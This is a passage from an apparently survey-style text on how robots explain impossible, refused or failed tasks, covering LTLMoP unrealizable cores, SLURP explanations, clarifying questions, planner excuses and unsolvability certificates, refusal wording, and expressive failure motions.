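Raman and Kress-Gazit outlined this procedure in the slides for their November 2013 paper and published it in full, with a proof, in 2014. The program keeps the user's assumptions, a starting state from which the robot fails, and the goal it cannot reach fixed. It then removes each safety rule in turn and checks whether a controller exists. If the task is still impossible, the conflict does not depend on that rule, and the program discards the rule. If the task becomes possible, the program puts the rule back. The rules that remain at the end form the core. For a deadlock,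 the program substitutes a goal that is always true and follows the same steps.

In the corridor task, the robot starts at the left end with its camera on and must reach the goal at the right end. Regions r2 to r8 lie between the two ends. The user's safety rules say that the robot must stay out of r5 while it senses a person and must always keep its camera on. The task includes no assumptions about when people appear.

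The map rules are on the same list of safety rules, one for each of the nine regions, so the procedure tests them too. The program removes each of them just as it removes an instruction, although nobody could do the same to a wall. With the user's two rules tested first, the procedure runs as follows:

| Rule removed | Effect on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out of r5 while sensing a person | It can go through r5 to the goal. | Possible, so keep the rule |
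| Always activate the camera | It still cannot enter r5. | Impossible, so discard the rule |
| Map rule for the starting region | It can jump straight from there to the goal. | Possible, so keep the rule |
| Map rule for r2 | It can go to r2 and jump to the goal. | Possible, so keep the rule |
| Map rule for r3 | It can go to r3 and jump to the goal. | Possible, so keep the rule |
| Map rule for r4 | It can go to r4 and jump over r5 to the goal. | Possible, so keep the rule |
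| Map rule for r5 | None, because it can never enter r5 if there is always a person. | Impossible, so discard the rule |
| Map rules for r6, r7, r8 and the goal, one at a time | None, because it never gets that far. | Impossible, so discard each rule |

The core therefore consists of the rule about people and the map rules for the four regions before r5, together with the fixed starting state and goal. The map rules belong there because the ban on r5 would not matter if the robot had another way past it. But the user cannot change the map rules, so a builder might reasonably hold them fixed along with the assumptions. Holding them fixed would reduce the eleven checks to two. It would also keep the program from showing the user an instruction that merely repeats a fact about the map, and whose withdrawal would change nothing. This can happen when the program tests the map rule first, discards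 it as unnecessary, and later keeps the instruction in its place.

Raman and Kress-Gazit describe their 2014 paper as the first to give a sound and complete algorithm for finding these cores in LTLMoP's form of logic, meaning that the algorithm always returns a result and the result is always a core. They first prove that the task is still impossible at the end, because the program discards a rule only if the task stays impossible without it. They then prove that every remaining rule is needed for the conflict. The program keeps a rule only if removing it made the task possible. The list at that point included every rule in the final list, and removing rules never makes a task harder, so removing the kept rule from the final list would make the task possible too.

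The proof covers only the safety rules. In the corridor task, the fixed starting state includes the camera being on, which is irrelevant to the conflict, but the procedure never tests it. The proof also assumes that the earlier analysis has found a goal that is impossible on its own. Suppose a robot must visit two hospital wards but, to prevent infection, must never enter one after it has been in the other. It can visit either ward, but not both. If its goal is only one of the visits, the task is already possible, so the procedure would keep every safety rule and return a list that is not a core.

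Removal is also slow. In the worst case, the time for each check grows in proportion to (m × n × N)³, where m is the number of environment goals, n is the number of robot goals and N is the number of possible combinations of true and false propositions. The corridor task has eleven propositions (nine regions, the camera and the person sensor), so N is 2¹¹, or 2,048. Adding one more sensor would double N and multiply the worst-case time by eight. The program repeats the check for every safety rule, whereas the counterstrategy method does only one such computation and then calls the solver. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore used SAT where they could and removal for the remaining livelocks. They left a systematic comparison of the two approaches for later.

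### When the missing piece is an assumption

All these procedures look for the conflict among the robot's requirements and take the user's assumptions as given. When Raman and Kress-Gazit reused the fire-fighting robot example in 2014, LTLMoP highlighted a much smaller group of rules than before, including the orders to stay put while radioing and to keep off the porch when not carrying anything. A user who saw these would naturally think of relaxing one of them. But in the 2012 version of the example, Raman and Kress-Gazit had made a working specification impossible by deleting the assumption that the robot never senses a person while on the porch.

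The user is right to change a rule if people do walk onto the porch, but should state the missing assumption instead if they cannot. A core cannot reveal a missing assumption, because it contains only requirements already in the specification. Other researchers had written programs that propose assumptions to add, in one case by analysing the counterstrategy. Lignos and colleagues planned to automate such suggestions in their own system.

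## Telling the user why the task is impossible

To turn a minimal core into a message, SLURP traces each formula in the core up the generation tree and groups the results by sentence. An instruction that produced several of the formulas therefore has one entry, with the relevant parts listed beside it.

For the kitchen conflict, Lignos and colleagues print a core of three formulas: the ban on the kitchen, the rule for updating the memory of a visit, and the goal of having that memory. The robot's reply begins with the goal. It traces the goal to the sentence "Go to the kitchen" (the user's "Visit the kitchen", slightly reworded in the published example) and reports that it "cannot achieve the sub-goal" of visiting the kitchen. Then it lists the statements that cause the problem:

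- "Don't go to the kitchen", because of "Do not go to 'kitchen'".
- "Go to the kitchen", because of "Visit 'kitchen'".

The robot's reply mentions the order to visit the kitchen twice because that order produced two of the three formulas, a goal and a memory rule. The reply opens with the goal, and the list of causes repeats the order because of the memory rule, which is technically a safety rule. The user doesn't need to know that the memory exists. In a deadlock, no particular goal is at fault, so the robot gives only the list of causes.

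### The camera and the meal round

The kitchen conflict is easy to spot without software. The hospital robot that must always have its camera on, but may not use it in restricted areas, is a better test. The ban alone produces nine rules, one for each restricted area on the hospital map. The robot's reply mentions only the three for the central, north and west halls, because those are the restricted areas where it could be one step after starting. The other six rules cover patient rooms, which the robot cannot reach that soon.

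The reply also lists "Avoid the lounge" and "Start in hall c". Both are part of the conflict, because the robot could otherwise film in the lounge, or start in the closet and film there. But the robot doesn't give either reason. It quotes "Avoid the lounge" and adds the paraphrase "Do not go to 'lounge'", so the user has to work out how the lounge relates to the camera. The reply is faithful, but it lists premises without explaining how they connect. To connect them, the user needs to know that the lounge opens off the central hall, and the reply includes nothing from the map.

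Reading out every map rule in the core would be a poor remedy, because even a correct core can be too long for a person to take in. The corridor core already had four map rules, and a longer corridor would have added more. The robot could instead mention the one adjacent room that matters. Because the core is minimal, the robot could also tell the user that withdrawing any one of the four instructions would end this conflict. The published reply leaves that out, though it is probably what the user most wants to know.

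In the second hospital example, the robot starts in the closet and has to carry meals from the kitchen to all six patient rooms without entering any public room. The public rooms are the lounge and the central hall, and the robot has to cross the central hall to complete the round. The robot explains only why it cannot deliver to room r1, because LTLMoP analyses one goal at a time and one blocked goal is enough to make the whole task impossible.

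Reporting one goal keeps the message short, but a user could easily conclude that r1 is the only problem, drop it from the round and be refused again because of a different room. SLURP also highlights the conflicting parts of the generation tree on screen, which is more useful. These include only the part of "Don't go into any public rooms" that concerns the central hall, so the user can let the robot cross the hall and still keep it out of the lounge.

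### Playing the robot

The third hospital example has two commands, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The robot can obey both as long as the person stays out of the kitchen, so a user who sees the two sentences quoted back may reasonably object that they don't conflict. Lignos and colleagues admit that even a human sometimes finds this kind of failure hard to summarise.

Raman and Kress-Gazit had already noticed that highlighting sentences gives the user no evidence that the task is impossible. For a deadlock, a program could print a sequence of events that leaves the robot without a legal move. For a livelock, one sequence may not convince the user, who can always wonder whether the robot should have acted differently. A full demonstration might have to show how events could keep the robot from succeeding whatever it tried.

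Their solution was a game in which the user plays the robot and LTLMoP plays the surroundings, following the counterstrategy. At each turn, the program sets the sensor readings. The user then clicks on a room to move to and switches the robot's devices on or off. The program blacks out the rooms the robot is not allowed to enter and shows an error if the user picks a forbidden action.

When the task is to get from the deck to the porch, the program first makes a person appear, which closes the kitchen. The user moves to the bedroom, hoping to go through the living room. The program then replaces the person with a fire, which closes the living room. The user returns to the deck, the program replaces the fire with a person, and the game is back where it was two moves earlier. Raman and Kress-Gazit expect the user to see by this point why the robot can never be sure of reaching the porch.

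Their hide-and-seek game ends even sooner. On the first turn, while the robot is still counting on the porch, the sensors report that it has found the other player. One rule now requires the robot to hide, another requires it to keep counting, and a third forbids it to do both. The screen shows "Checkmate: no possible system moves".

Lignos and colleagues extended the game to explain why a move is forbidden. In the "Follow me" task, the program moves the person into the kitchen. If the user tries to make the robot follow, the program runs a one-step version of the SAT check on the robot's current state, the attempted move and all the safety rules. It then displays the instruction that forbids the move, "Avoid the kitchen". The user can remove that instruction or add an assumption that the person will never go into the kitchen.

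The game probably suits an engineer at a desk better than a nurse whose hands are full. It also doesn't prove to players that the task is impossible, though it may persuade them. A player who keeps losing has to trust LTLMoP's analysis that no cleverer move would work.

### Asking the user about the surroundings

The program's winning move has the robot find its opponent while it is still counting on the porch. This would not happen with a real robot, but nobody had given the program an assumption that rules it out. The user has to notice that the move is absurd and write that assumption. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), the robot instead works out a suitable assumption and asks the user whether it is true.

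They used Baxter, a two-armed research robot, to sort and stack coloured cubes. Suppose the user says, "Pick up the blue cube with your right hand." The software translates this into a goal of picking up and a rule against doing so when the robot sees no blue cube or its right gripper is full. No controller can guarantee the goal, since a blue cube might never appear. The robot then proceeds as follows:

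1. It tries to build a controller from the instruction alone. If the instruction is unsatisfiable, no assumption will help, and Boteanu and colleagues leave the explanation to earlier methods such as SLURP's.
2. If the instruction is unrealizable, the robot adds what it can currently see, such as a blue cube and an open bin, and tries again.
3. If that fails, it computes a counterstrategy and derives an assumption that would defeat it. Here the assumption is that the robot will always eventually see a blue cube.
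4. It turns the assumption into a yes-or-no question, using the user's own words for the object: "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
5. If the user says yes, it adds the assumption and tries again. It continues until it has a controller or the user has rejected every suggestion.

When another cube is on top of the one the robot needs, the question includes "will you remove the block on top of red cube?" For the person at the table, this is a request for help, although the logic represents it as an assumption about the surroundings.

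The questions do not quite match the formulas. "Always eventually" allows the blue cube to disappear for a while if it comes back, but "remain within reach" does not. A user who answers yes promises more than the robot needs, which is harmless. But a user who plans to borrow the cube for a minute may answer no and reject an assumption that is true.

A mistaken yes is worse than a mistaken no, because the robot's guarantee then rests on a false assumption, and the robot may never be able to tell. However long it has waited for a blue cube, one could still appear, so no observation can contradict the assumption that one will "always eventually" appear. A builder who uses such questions would be wise to add a time limit, after which the robot asks again.

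Sometimes a task appears impossible because the robot's map is incomplete. Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The robot's map included three of the station's modules, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, but not the connections between them. In one test, a person told the robot that Kibo was connected to Harmony, then sent it from Kibo to Columbus, which was impossible on its map. The robot added one possible connection at a time to a copy of the map, checked whether a controller for the task then existed, and asked the person about each connection that would work. It first asked whether Kibo was connected to Columbus, and the person said no. It then asked whether Harmony was connected to Columbus, and the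 person said yes. The exchange took about ten seconds of computing.

This example shows how much an explanation depends on the robot's model. Before the second answer, the robot could have proved that the trip was impossible and produced a correct core, even though the real station had an open route. The method is also limited because it tests only one missing fact at a time. If both connections had been missing from the robot's model, it could have asked only about a direct link from Kibo to Columbus, and it would have had nothing left to suggest after the person said no.

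The models described so far also leave out the robot's physical dynamics, such as how long it takes to stop. Lignos and colleagues state that their system cannot explain failures of this kind. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that must visit two rooms and avoid the door between them when it is closed. The user assumes that the door always eventually opens again. This task is possible on the map, but a heavy robot may be unable to stop if the door closes just as it arrives. The remedy is to add another assumption: "The door must not close if within 1 meter of it."

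DeCastro and colleagues divide the space into a fine grid, include the robot's motion in the specification, and generate such revisions automatically. Some revisions restrict the surroundings and others restrict the robot. They warn that the revised task may not be the one the user intended, because the program chooses the revisions without the user. The program therefore states each revision in plain language, for instance that the task will work as long as nobody is present when the robot is within two metres of the hallway.

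Li, Siva and colleagues, in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, also work closer to the robot's movements. Their system uses a motion planner that can prove no path exists, and software that recognises where people are and what situation they are in. When privacy concerns prevent the robot from reaching a place, the system can give the user a visual explanation. They tested it in a simulated medical environment.

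### Changing the robot or the task

Even if the user's instructions are consistent and nothing in the surroundings prevents the task, it may still be impossible because the robot lacks a necessary skill. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, by Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit, presents a program that suggests what the missing skill might be. The program generates candidate skills by combining the starting conditions of the robot's existing skills with new effects, and checks whether each candidate would make the task possible.

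Researchers tested the program on a Baxter robot that could move three blocks around a table in ten ways. In one test, they forbade the robot to put the green block in a location it normally passed through. The program tried 62 candidates and returned six suggestions in 9.9 minutes. One workable suggestion was to move the block straight from its raised platform to its destination. Others were physically impossible, including one that would have left the block floating in the air. When the researchers deleted a skill altogether, the program had no information to narrow its search. It took 325 minutes to search the candidates and returned 68 suggestions.

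A list of 68 possible skills is hardly an explanation, and only someone who can program the robot could use it. Pacheck and colleagues used it themselves. They gave the robot the direct move, recorded it 57 times, and found that all their impossible tasks had become possible. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) builds on this work and looks for changes the robot can physically make. Its method can also change what happens in the middle of a skill, for example when a table-setting robot carries drinks over electronics.

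A robot can also change the task. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) describes a household robot asked to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household is having the counter painted and has told the robot not to use it, so the robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table and explains why.

Lee and colleagues showed 162 people online one of six such stories, each in four versions. In one version, the robot neither changed the task nor explained anything. In the other three, it changed the task and gave an explanation, which ranged from the type of conflict to the full reasons for both the conflict and the change. People reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot changed the task and explained itself than when it did neither. Because no version included only one of the two, this difference could have come from the change, the explanation or both. Participants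 also identified risks involving safety, privacy and complexity. A second study, in which 24 people met a physical robot, found that these risks called for different strategies.

### Which response suits which failure

The "Follow me" task allows all three kinds of response. The robot could name the conflict and let the user lift the ban on the kitchen. It could ask whether the user will stay out of the kitchen. Or it could propose to wait at the kitchen door until the user comes out.

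When a user's wishes conflict, it is safest for the robot to explain the conflict, because only the user knows which wish matters more. In the camera example, the ban on filming in restricted areas was meant to protect privacy. If the robot had silently weakened that ban to make the task possible, it would have removed the instruction that patients cared about most.

A question is better when the task depends on a fact that the user knows and the robot doesn't, such as whether two modules are connected. But the user must be able to answer it. A hospital visitor can promise to stay out of the kitchen, but not that nobody will close a door when the robot is a metre away. People who want the robot to keep working also have a reason to say yes without thinking, so a robot should not ask such questions about anything dangerous.

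Proposing a changed task saves the user the most effort. It suits cases where the substitute is close to the original and easy to undo, such as putting groceries on a table. For the reasons DeCastro and colleagues give, the robot should describe the change before it acts whenever a mistake would be serious. It should send suggestions for new skills to whoever maintains it, and tell the user plainly that it cannot yet do what they asked.

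### Do people repair their instructions faster?

The published demonstrations do not show whether these explanations help users. The Junior study left out impossible commands, and Lignos and colleagues presented the hospital replies only as worked examples. Boteanu and colleagues measured how well their software translated instructions, but not how well people answered its questions. The software fully recovered 42 of 60 instructions, even though they tested it on the same instructions they had trained it on. Rosser and colleagues timed the computer and deliberately left out the time a person needed to think and type.

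No later study seems to have directly tested explanations of conflicting instructions. Such a test would give people impossible tasks and compare a bare refusal, a list of the conflicting sentences and the game. It would have to record both how long people took to repair each task and whether the repaired task was still what they wanted, since they could remove a conflict quickly by deleting every instruction.

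The closest experiment concerns robots that learn from demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study with a real robot arm whose objectives left something unspecified, involving a person in one task and a laptop in the other. Before giving corrective demonstrations, participants either received no feedback, watched the robot's behaviour, or heard an explanation that named the feature the robot needed help with. The study was designed to test whether the explanation led to better and less mentally demanding corrections. This comes much closer to measuring repair than a trust questionnaire does, but participants corrected the robot by showing it what to do, whereas someone with two conflicting sentences has to decide which one to give up.

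## Explaining refusals and failures when the robot uses a planner or a script

Many robots use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, or follow scripts that programmers have written for each task. Without a specification in temporal logic, these robots have no conflicting formulas to trace back to the user's sentences, so their explanations have to come from whatever the planner or script records about the problem.

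### When there is no plan

A planner works from a description of the starting situation, the goal and the robot's possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects. For example, unlocking a door requires the right key and leaves the door unlocked. In classical planning, which most of this work uses, every action has exactly its stated effects and the description includes everything relevant about the situation. The surroundings cannot interfere, so there is no distinction between unsatisfiable and unrealizable tasks, and any task without a plan is called unsolvable.

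*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example of an unsolvable task. A robot in room 0 has to get to room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1, door 2 leads to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1.

If a planner finds a plan, anyone can check it by following the steps. If it reports that no plan exists, the user has to take its word. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, therefore had the planner produce a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate is a set of situations that meets three conditions:

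- The starting situation is in the set.
- No situation in the set satisfies the goal.
- No action leads out of the set.

Whatever the robot does, it stays inside the set and never reaches the goal. In the key puzzle, the set can consist of a single situation, because the robot starts with no key and two locked doors and can do nothing. Most certificates are far larger. A planner that searches exhaustively collects every situation it can reach and encodes them in a logical structure. In one test, the planner identified 212 unsolvable tasks and produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checking program verified 123 within its time and memory limits. These certificates establish that the planner is right, but a person who read one would learn little about why the task is impossible.

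A proof that a task is impossible can be easy to read if the problem is geometric. Li and colleagues' privacy system draws its proof on the map as a closed outline separating the robot from its destination. The outline runs only through walls and areas the robot must avoid to protect people's privacy. In 450 simulated trials, people's positions blocked the robot 25 times, and the system drew an outline each time. The user can see at a glance whose privacy area blocks the robot, although Li and colleagues have not yet tested the maps on users.

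### Excuses

Göbelbecker and colleagues had worked on a household robot whose camera sometimes missed an object on a table, so the planner could not find a plan for any order involving that object. To let the robot tell the user what had gone wrong, they wrote a program that looks for an "excuse", a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. A robot that cannot tidy the kitchen table might reply that it could do so if the kitchen door were unlocked. The program may not change any fact that the goal concerns. Otherwise, a robot told to go to room 1 could always say that it would have succeeded if it had already been there.

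Even a small puzzle has many excuses, so Göbelbecker and colleagues rank them. An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes, such as moving both keys to room 0 when moving one would be enough. A good excuse also traces the failure back as far as possible. "If door 1 were unlocked" is not a good excuse, because the robot could unlock door 1 itself if door 2 were open. The builder assigns a penalty to each kind of change, and a perfect excuse is the good excuse with the lowest total penalty.

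Sometimes tracing excuses back leads in a circle. If door 2 were open, the robot could eventually fetch the key to door 2, and if it had that key, it could open the door. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song *There's a Hole in the Bucket* and count both excuses as good.

To find an excuse, the program gives the planner extra actions that change the starting situation. The planner can use them only before the robot's first real action, and each carries a high penalty, so it uses as few as it can. The extra actions in the finished plan are the excuse. On larger versions of the key puzzle, with the rooms in a ring, a fast search took about a second for 3 rooms and nearly 14 minutes for 16. From 6 rooms upwards, its excuses had a higher total penalty than necessary. A search that guaranteed the lowest penalty solved no puzzle with more than 12 rooms within half an hour.

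An excuse is useful to someone who can make the change, but it may still puzzle them. A person who asked the robot to go to room 1 will not immediately see why the robot needs door 2 unlocked. Göbelbecker and colleagues also did not consider changes to the goal, because people would not usually call giving up a goal an excuse. But users with several goals may be willing to drop one. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents handle the conversation about a plan. The system lists conflicting goals when the user asks why a task is unsolvable, much as a minimal core does, and lists sets of goals to give up when the user asks how to make it solvable.

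### The first step the robot cannot reach

Sreedharan, Srivastava, Smith and Kambhampati, who wrote *Why Can’t You Do That HAL?*, considered certificates too hard for people to understand and thought that excuses might not explain enough in complicated tasks. They start from the fact that the user expected the task to be possible. Such a user either doesn't know some detail of the problem or hasn't worked out its consequences. Their program looks for the missing detail, and for the point at which the plan the user probably had in mind breaks down:

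1. The builder lists details that users may not know. The program can leave out any combination of these, together with the preconditions that mention them. It searches for the details that are cheapest to communicate and that make the problem unsolvable when it puts them back.
2. It moves to a slightly simpler version of the problem, which does have a plan, and works out the landmarks. These are subgoals that every successful plan must achieve at some point.
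3. It returns to the unsolvable version and tests the landmarks in order. The robot reports the first one it cannot achieve, along with the details from the first step.

This works because leaving out details, like removing rules from a specification, never makes a task harder. If the simplified problem has no plan, neither does the full one, so the explanation is faithful even though it is incomplete.

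In the key puzzle, suppose the user may not know that the doors are locked or where the keys are. With two details, there are four versions of the problem:

| Details included | Can the robot reach room 1? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes, it goes straight in. |
| Locks only | Yes, it unlocks door 1, because this version doesn't require it to be holding the key. |
| Key positions only | Yes, because no door is locked. |
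| Both | No. |

The user therefore needs both details. The program then leaves out the key positions again and finds that, in every plan, the robot must unlock door 1 before entering room 1. When the program restores the key positions, the robot cannot unlock door 1. The robot would explain that it cannot unlock door 1 because the doors are locked and each key is behind the other door. This is easier to follow than an excuse about door 2, but it leaves the user to work out what to do.

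The program can also explain why a suggested alternative won't work. In another example, a mission controller asks why a rover doesn't collect a rock sample from point P4 and a soil sample from P7. The program adds those two actions as requirements and explains why the new problem is unsolvable. The rover can't reach P4 because it can't cross some rough ground that the controller doesn't know about. Someone still has to translate the controller's question into a formal requirement, a step that Sreedharan and colleagues left for later.

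They tested the program on five problems from each of eight planning domains. Average times ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to 34 minutes for rovers with too little energy. To estimate how much a user would have to take in, they counted the places where the relevant details appeared in the problem description. For satellite problems, the explanation averaged 6 places and the full description 43.6. But in one of the harder domains, the figures were 842.8 and 881.2, so the user would have had to learn almost everything. In five of the domains, the researchers had made the problems unsolvable by forbidding a landmark, which guaranteed that the program had a landmark to find.

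In two online studies, people chose which explanations they preferred. They read a conversation in which Alice asks Bob to send a package by plane and Bob explains why he can't. Every explanation mentioned that the trucks had limited fuel. In the first study, Bob could add that the package therefore couldn't reach the airport, add this and one failed plan, or add three failed plans. Of the 39 people who gave valid answers, 95% chose one of the two shorter explanations, which is convincing evidence of a preference. In the second study, the option with three failed plans was replaced by one with a single failed plan. About 75% of 60 people chose an explanation that included the unreachable airport, but this is weak evidence because two of the three options included it, so random choices would have produced 67%. Neither study tested whether people understood the problem better or could fix it.

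The method assumes that the world changes in discrete steps. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) extends it to problems where some quantities change continuously, using waypoints that any solution would have to pass through. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) takes up the same idea but still describes explaining why a problem is unsolvable as a largely open question.

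### "I can't" and "I won't"

A robot may also refuse a task that it could do. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command:

- Knowledge: it knows how to do the task.
- Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
- Priority and timing: it can do it now.
- Social role and obligation: the person giving the order is entitled to its help.
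- Permissibility: the task breaks no ethical or social rule.

They built a first version of these checks into DIARC, a cognitive architecture that combines language understanding, a store of beliefs and a library of action scripts. When someone gives a command, the program first looks for a script. If it finds none, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." The program then checks obligation and permission. The robot adopts the goal only if it has an obligation to the speaker and no permission to decline. A supervisor can give most orders, but some are reserved for an administrator. The robot may decline anything that could harm someone, including itself. If the command passes these checks, the robot starts the script. The script may still fail for a physical reason. The robot reports the reason if it has one, and otherwise says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

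Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a surface. A person tells it to walk forward. The script turns on the robot's sonar, finds nothing to step on and stops, and the robot says it cannot go because there is no support ahead. The robot now has the missing support stored as a belief, so the repeated order fails the permission check before the script starts. The robot replies, "But, it is unsafe." The person promises to catch it, and the robot accepts this as an exception to its safety rule. When the person gives the order again, the robot walks forward.

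The robot gives two different reasons for avoiding the same danger. The second is better because the robot was able to walk off the edge, so "cannot" was the wrong word. The wording affects what the listener does next. A listener may respond to "can't" by repairing the robot, teaching it or finding another one, but if the robot won't do something, the listener needs to know which rule forbids it so that they can remove the danger, ask an administrator or drop the request. For example, if a hospital robot says it "can't" enter a patient's room when it has orders to stay out, a visitor might hold the door open for it.

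Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the phrasing of a refusal is important, and review what should guide it. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a robot should refuse more bluntly when it is asked to commit a more serious violation. When a robot can't do a task because of a breakdown, it need not rebuke the person, who has done nothing wrong by asking.

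Because the program checks knowledge before obligation, someone could spend an hour teaching the robot a task and only then find out that they have no authority to order it. A bigger worry is that the robot took the person's word when they promised to catch it. A builder would want to limit who can lift a safety rule this way. Briggs and Scheutz presented their conversations as demonstrations and had not yet evaluated the system systematically.

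### Wording a failure

In *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues (2020) developed the approach further in DIARC and tested it on people. Their program distinguishes four types of failure. Action ignorance means the robot has no script for an action it needs. An obligation failure means the speaker lacks the authority to give the order. A condition failure means something the script requires is not true, for example because an object is in the way. An execution failure happens after the robot has begun, for example when it starts its motors and they do not engage.

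The program then fills in one of four sentence templates. The letters in their names give the order in which the sentence mentions the goal (G), the action that failed (A) and the reason (R). Each sentence begins "I cannot prepare the product because":

| Template | How the sentence continues |
|---|---|
| GA | I cannot weigh it. |
| GR | the scale is occupied. |
| GGAR | to prepare it I must weigh it, but the scale is occupied. |
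| GGAAR | to prepare it I must weigh it, and I cannot weigh it because the scale is occupied. |

The reason comes from the check that failed, so the explanation is faithful as long as the robot's beliefs are correct. If its camera mistakes a shadow for an object on the scale, the robot will report that the scale is occupied.

In an online study by Thielstrom and colleagues, 100 people each watched four videos of a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, failing to prepare a product. Each video showed a different type of failure, and each person heard only one explanation template. After each video, participants chose from five ways to let the robot finish the task, such as clearing the scale or repairing the robot's vision sensors. People who heard the GA template chose the right remedy significantly less often than the other participants. They also found the explanations less helpful than people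 who heard either of the two longest templates did. The three templates that included a reason did not differ significantly from one another.

GA unsurprisingly did worst at identifying the remedy, because "I cannot weigh it" doesn't tell a listener whether to clear the scale or teach the robot to weigh things. More usefully, the short GR sentence did about as well as sentences twice as long, although with only 25 people per template the study could have missed a modest difference. A builder could reasonably start with GR and add that preparing the product involves weighing it when the listener may not know this. The question about remedies is a better test than a preference rating because it measures whether people know what to do next.

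### Showing the attempt

Some failures are purely physical, as when a robot grips a cup that is too heavy to lift or pushes a shelf that will not move. If the robot just stops, people watching might not know what it was trying to do. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the robot show them by moving the rest of its body as its hand would have moved if it could go further. For example, when the robot cannot lift the cup, it keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow.

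A program computes this movement by optimisation, which means searching for the movement with the lowest score. If ξ₀ to ξ_T are the successive positions of the robot's joints, the score is:

c + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

The second term adds up the squared changes from one position to the next, so it favours smooth movement, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The hand must stay where it got stuck, and the robot must not hit anything. The first term, c, measures how badly the movement conveys the task:

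c = −Σ (distance the body part moves) × (distance the hand should have moved) × (cos θ)ᵏ

The sum covers the elbow, shoulder and base. For each, θ is the angle between its movement and the movement the hand should have made, so large movements in the right direction give the lowest score. Kwon and colleagues set k to 3 for their final movements, so a part that moves 60 degrees off course counts for an eighth as much as one that moves in the right direction (cos 60° is ½, and ½ cubed is ⅛).

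More obvious formulas worked less well. When the program tried to reproduce the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down. When it tried to make each body part move as it would have in a successful push, the robot swung to the left. The computation takes about half a second if the robot's base stays still and a few seconds if the base moves, so a robot could run it when it gets stuck.

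In two preliminary studies of 60 people each, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and found three repetitions clearer than one. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated PR2 that could not do one of five tasks. Half saw the computed attempt, and half saw the best existing automatic method, in which the robot repeatedly moved its hand back and returned to the point of failure. Given four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the computed attempt ranked the right one first, compared with 60% of the others.

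People were less sure of the cause. The correct cause, out of five, had an average rank of 1.98 with the attempt and 3.02 with the repeated failure. Kwon and colleagues also accepted a second cause as plausible, that the robot was not strong enough, because no movement of this kind can show whether a cup is too heavy or the robot too weak. Participants also rated the robot that made the attempt as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it, though higher ratings alone do not show that they would rely on it at the right times.

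Kwon and colleagues did not compare movement with speech or determine when a robot should use both. Movement seems better when the obstacle is physical and someone is already watching, especially in a noisy workshop or among people who do not share a language. It also shows which object is stuck, which might be awkward to describe in words. But movement cannot convey a flat battery, a missing script or a lack of authority, and the method does not cover failures of grasping or perception. For those, the robot needs words, or a map if the problem is a blocked route.

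The attempt is also partly a performance, since raising the elbow does not help lift the cup. It is still a faithful explanation if the cup's weight stopped the robot. A robot ordered not to touch the cup should not make the same movement, because an onlooker would think it needed help and might pick up the cup.

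## Answering questions about an unexpected action

A robot that refuses or fails a task can usually report the rule or check that stopped it. When a robot does something surprising but successful, no check has failed, so nothing in its software marks the reason. To answer "Why did you do that?", a program has to pick the reason out of everything the robot sensed, believed and planned at the time, then put it in words the listener knows.

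### From coordinates to hallways

The 2011 world model by Lomas and colleagues stores a robot's surroundings in two layers. The lower layer consists of grids that ordinary route planners can read. One grid marks which cells are free, another lists the objects in each cell from the bottom up ("table, plate, apple"), and a third gives the terrain. The upper layer is a network of named things, such as people, keys and trees, connected by relations such as "near" and "above". Each thing has attributes, including its type, when the robot last sensed it and where the information came from. The upper layer also holds the robot's goals and current plans.

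Translation functions convert information between the layers. For example, "near A" in the upper layer becomes "within 2 meters of A's position" in the lower one. In a simulated burning building, trapped people told a robot that a key was "near the desk in the room with one table and one desk" and asked it to open a locked door. The robot added the key to the upper layer, and a translation function placed it at the most likely spot on the grid. A standard planner could then find a route to a key the robot had never seen. The robot gave a firefighter directions to the extinguisher in the upper layer's terms instead of the planner's waypoints. Lomas and colleagues assumed the robot could already recognise objects and handle speech, so these simulations tested only the world model.

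In 2012 the group turned to questions about the robot's own actions. This work includes the exchange in which the robot says it turned left because it "detected a person at the end of the hallway". The abstract of Lomas and colleagues' two-page paper mentions experiments but gives no results, and it doesn't explain how the program singled out the person from everything else the robot had detected.

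An observation explains an action only if the listener also knows the goal or rule that connects the two. If a robot says it turned left because there was a person in the hallway, the answer is incomplete. The robot might have been avoiding people, or it might have been looking for them and taking a quicker route to this one. A listener who guesses wrong will expect the opposite behaviour next time.

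### The current goal

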